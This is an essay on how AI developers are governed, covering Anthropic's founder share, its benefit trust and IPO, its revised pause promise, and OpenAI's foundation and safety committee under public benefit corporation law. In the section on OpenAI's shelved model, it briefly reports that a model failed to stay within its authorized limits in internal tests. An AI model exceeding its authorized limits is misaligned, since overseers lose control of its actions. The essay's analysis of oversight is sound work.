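Anthropic's first confidential draft prospectus had no special founders' share, but the company added one in a later draft, according to The Legal 500. This single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, even if Anthropic issues more stock, and has no claim on profits. The founders hold it through a company called Founder LLC and decide by majority how to vote it, so four of them can control its vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in proportion to those of the other shareholders.

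The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it begins to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. After that, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, Reuters reports, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year.

The general vote fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, elects the other four directors and can remove them, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trust has places for five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. They choose new trustees themselves and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

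The trustees are not completely separate from the founders, who helped choose the first ones. The trust must also notify the board's nominating committee before it appoints anyone, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies that someone controls. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", as quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

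The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It can elect four directors, a majority of the board, who are willing to do so. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own Class E shares for votes on special matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

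It is less clear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that the board make that decision. If managers can release a model without asking the board, the trust might have to respond after its release.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the $83 offer price, they were worth about $141 billion, or roughly 13% of the company. That is about $20 billion per founder. The founders have pledged to give 80% to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

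### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director, under an agreement with California's attorney general. A safety committee within the foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but only if it learns of the danger and is willing to overrule Altman.

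Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to address this by keeping the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

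OpenAI must also answer to public officials. If its foundation failed to use its powers, California's attorney general could try to enforce OpenAI's agreement with the state. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable agreement, so the public depends more on their judgement.

### What public benefit directors must balance

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. The directors of such a company must balance three things: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

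Directors of an ordinary company have less freedom to consider outsiders than directors of a public benefit corporation. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta did to the other companies in his portfolio. A Delaware judge dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. An ordinary board can still pay for safety if it believes this will help the business in the long run. The public benefit form matters most when a precaution would cost shareholders money even in the long run.

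The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. A board could delay a model to protect the public, or release it to benefit customers and shareholders. Anthropic says its directors are protected from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests.

OpenAI's stricter charter requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' interests, on safety and security questions, according to CNA. This rule would give a board a better legal reason to stop a profitable but dangerous model. The board would still have to decide whether releasing the model served the mission, which includes spreading the benefits of AI.

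Few people can sue over a failure to balance these interests. Delaware law reserves such suits for shareholders who own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold alone, and investors can combine their holdings to reach it. But someone who caught a virus designed with an AI model's help could not bring this kind of suit, because directors owe the public no duty under this part of the law.

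Shareholders have hardly ever used the right. CNA notes that courts have decided very few cases on these companies' duties. In one of them, in 2026, a Delaware judge gave boards more freedom by ruling that a public benefit corporation does not have to get the highest reasonable price when it is sold. A board could therefore reject the highest bidder if it thought a lower bidder would be more careful with the company's models.

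Owners can also give up a company's benefit corporation status. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but dropped that status in 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

### The case for keeping investors out

Financial investors may reject a precaution that is worthwhile for everyone else. In the earlier example, skipping a precaution added $30 billion to a developer's value but cost society an expected $200 billion. Founders with half the votes can choose the precaution anyway. If they own 13% of the company, as Anthropic's founders roughly do, they give up $3.9 billion of the $30 billion, and other shareholders give up the remaining $26.1 billion.

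Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. The company says it has chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it can use its computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

These examples show that Anthropic sometimes turns down revenue, but not that it would do so when its survival was at stake. Avoiding video generation also frees computing power for more profitable products. A better test would be whether it would delay its most important model while rivals released theirs.

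Investors were clearly willing to pay a great deal for shares in Anthropic, a company they could not control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public benefit status, but Anthropic sold them above its expected price range. Nobody can tell how much more they would have sold for without the founders' share and the trust.

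### The case for letting them in

The same protection works against investors who want more safety. The Straits Times gives Meta as an example. For years the company resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns at its annual meetings about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. If Meta had listened earlier, it might have protected both children and shareholders.

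Founder control does not explain every defeat, though. Even the most popular AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet in the earlier table would have failed under one vote per share.

A controlling founder can also become less careful, and shareholders cannot remove him. Anthropic divides power among seven founders and a trust, so one person's change of mind matters less there than at SpaceX or Meta. But the founders have worked together for years and hold almost equal stakes, so they may well all make the same mistake.

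Denying shareholders control leaves other business pressures in place. According to Zinner, seven companies bought non-voting shares in Anthropic's private placement, and five of them already supply the company with chips or computing capacity. Contracts with suppliers govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Even if no shareholder can vote for a faster release, a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments still needs revenue.

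### What research says about control

Most research on unequal voting rights is about whether they cost shareholders money. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that American companies with two classes of shares tended to be worth more when insiders were entitled to a larger part of the profits, and less when insiders held more of the votes. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that chief executives tended to be paid more, and companies tended to make worse acquisitions, when the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership was wider.

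So founders with secure control often use it for things other than the public good. But these studies measure success by shareholder gains, and by that measure a company that spent heavily to protect outsiders could look badly managed.

The effect of unequal voting rights on a company's valuation may also change as the company ages. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* that companies whose shares carried unequal votes tended to list at higher valuations than similar companies with equal votes, but that this advantage faded over the following years and eventually became a disadvantage. This is a reason to worry about founders keeping control indefinitely, since those who impressed investors at the listing may be less suited to running the company a decade later.

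Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster directly studied harm to outsiders in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020). Using US greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016, they found that independent private companies polluted less and were less likely to incur environmental penalties than comparable listed companies. Private companies owned by investment firms did no better than listed ones. This supports the argument that pressure from financial investors can make a company more harmful.

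But among the listed companies, those with more mutual fund ownership also had lower emissions, which supports the opposite argument. Both results are correlations. Careful owners may prefer to stay private, and mutual funds may prefer to buy shares in cleaner companies.

Few public benefit corporations have listed their shares, so there is less evidence about them after listing. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the largest of these companies and found that most of the purposes in their charters were too vague to have legal force or to reliably restrain the company. They also found that the form leaves power with shareholders, much as in an ordinary company. If they are right, Anthropic's share classes and trust protect its mission more than its status as a public benefit corporation does.

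### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which then controlled the business, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. On paper, the board had about as much protection from investors as a company's board can have, because investors had no vote on the decision and the directors had no duty to increase investors' profits.

Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of his removal. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to a campaign by Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

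Investors' pressure on OpenAI's board is well documented, but the board was not clearly making a safety decision. An independent review later found that it had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The episode shows that investors and employees can defeat a board without any votes, but not that they would defeat one that had stopped a dangerous model. Employees might support such a board if it showed them alarming test results, which OpenAI's directors never did.

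Anthropic's lawyer, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers at the time that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Anthropic's employees also own valuable shares, some of which they have been able to sell since the listing. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. They might also be able to vote with the founders to overrule the trust, which OpenAI's employees could not do.

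### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

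The policy therefore documents the role of competition. A company that thinks a rival would overtake it can argue that stopping alone would not prevent a catastrophe and would leave the most advanced models with less careful developers. That argument could be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that earns more by continuing.

Investors' role in the change can only be inferred. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion private funding round less than two weeks earlier, and those investors would have lost money in a long pause. But nobody has published evidence that an investor asked for the change. Managers may not have needed to be asked, since they knew a company that stopped releasing models would struggle to raise more money.

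The change also weakens the argument that protection from shareholders keeps a developer careful. Anthropic had no public shareholders in February 2026, and that month the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner. Neither protection preserved the old promise. The trustees may have agreed that pausing alone was pointless, or disagreed but thought the matter did not justify replacing directors.

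### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of its newest model over security concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a developer giving up revenue for safety, and OpenAI had no public shareholders at the time.

The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI's structure made the difference. A model that exceeds its limits also endangers customers, so investors had reasons to want it held back too. Either Altman or the foundation's safety committee could have stopped the release. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee had to intervene, because private companies don't have to publish much about their governance.

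OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing is just as hard to interpret. The reports of weak investor demand came months after Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns, so they do not prove that money was the real reason. Investors who hoped to sell their shares in an offering had a reason to oppose the delay, but nothing published shows whether they did.

### Could anything hold Anthropic to its word?

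On Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. According to Hindustan Times, he also said that the listing "puts the company in a stronger financial position" and so strengthened its resolve. He has a point, since a company with more than $200 billion in reserves can afford to delay a model longer than one that is running out of money.

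The share structure protects that promise from shareholders, who cannot win a general vote against the founders or elect a majority of the board. An outside buyer could not take over Anthropic just by buying all of its Class A shares, because these carry only 49.9% of the general vote.

But nothing in the structure requires the founders to keep the promise. The charter requires directors to balance safety against other interests, but does not give safety priority. Shareholders could sue if the board ignored the public benefit altogether, but probably not if it considered the danger and decided to release the model anyway. Anthropic wrote its earlier promise to pause into a formal policy and still changed it.

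The trust has the best chance of enforcing the promise, because it can replace four directors without shareholder approval. To use that power, the trustees would have to learn of the danger in time and be willing to confront the founders and thousands of employees whose wealth depends on the shares.

Now that Anthropic is listed, outsiders would at least find out about some of these conflicts. A listed company must report a director's departure on Form 8-K. If its executives know that the director resigned because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the filing must describe the disagreement. The company must also publish any letter the director writes about it. A director who resigned over an unsafe release could therefore make the dispute public, even if Anthropic's lawyers considered the danger immaterial to investors.
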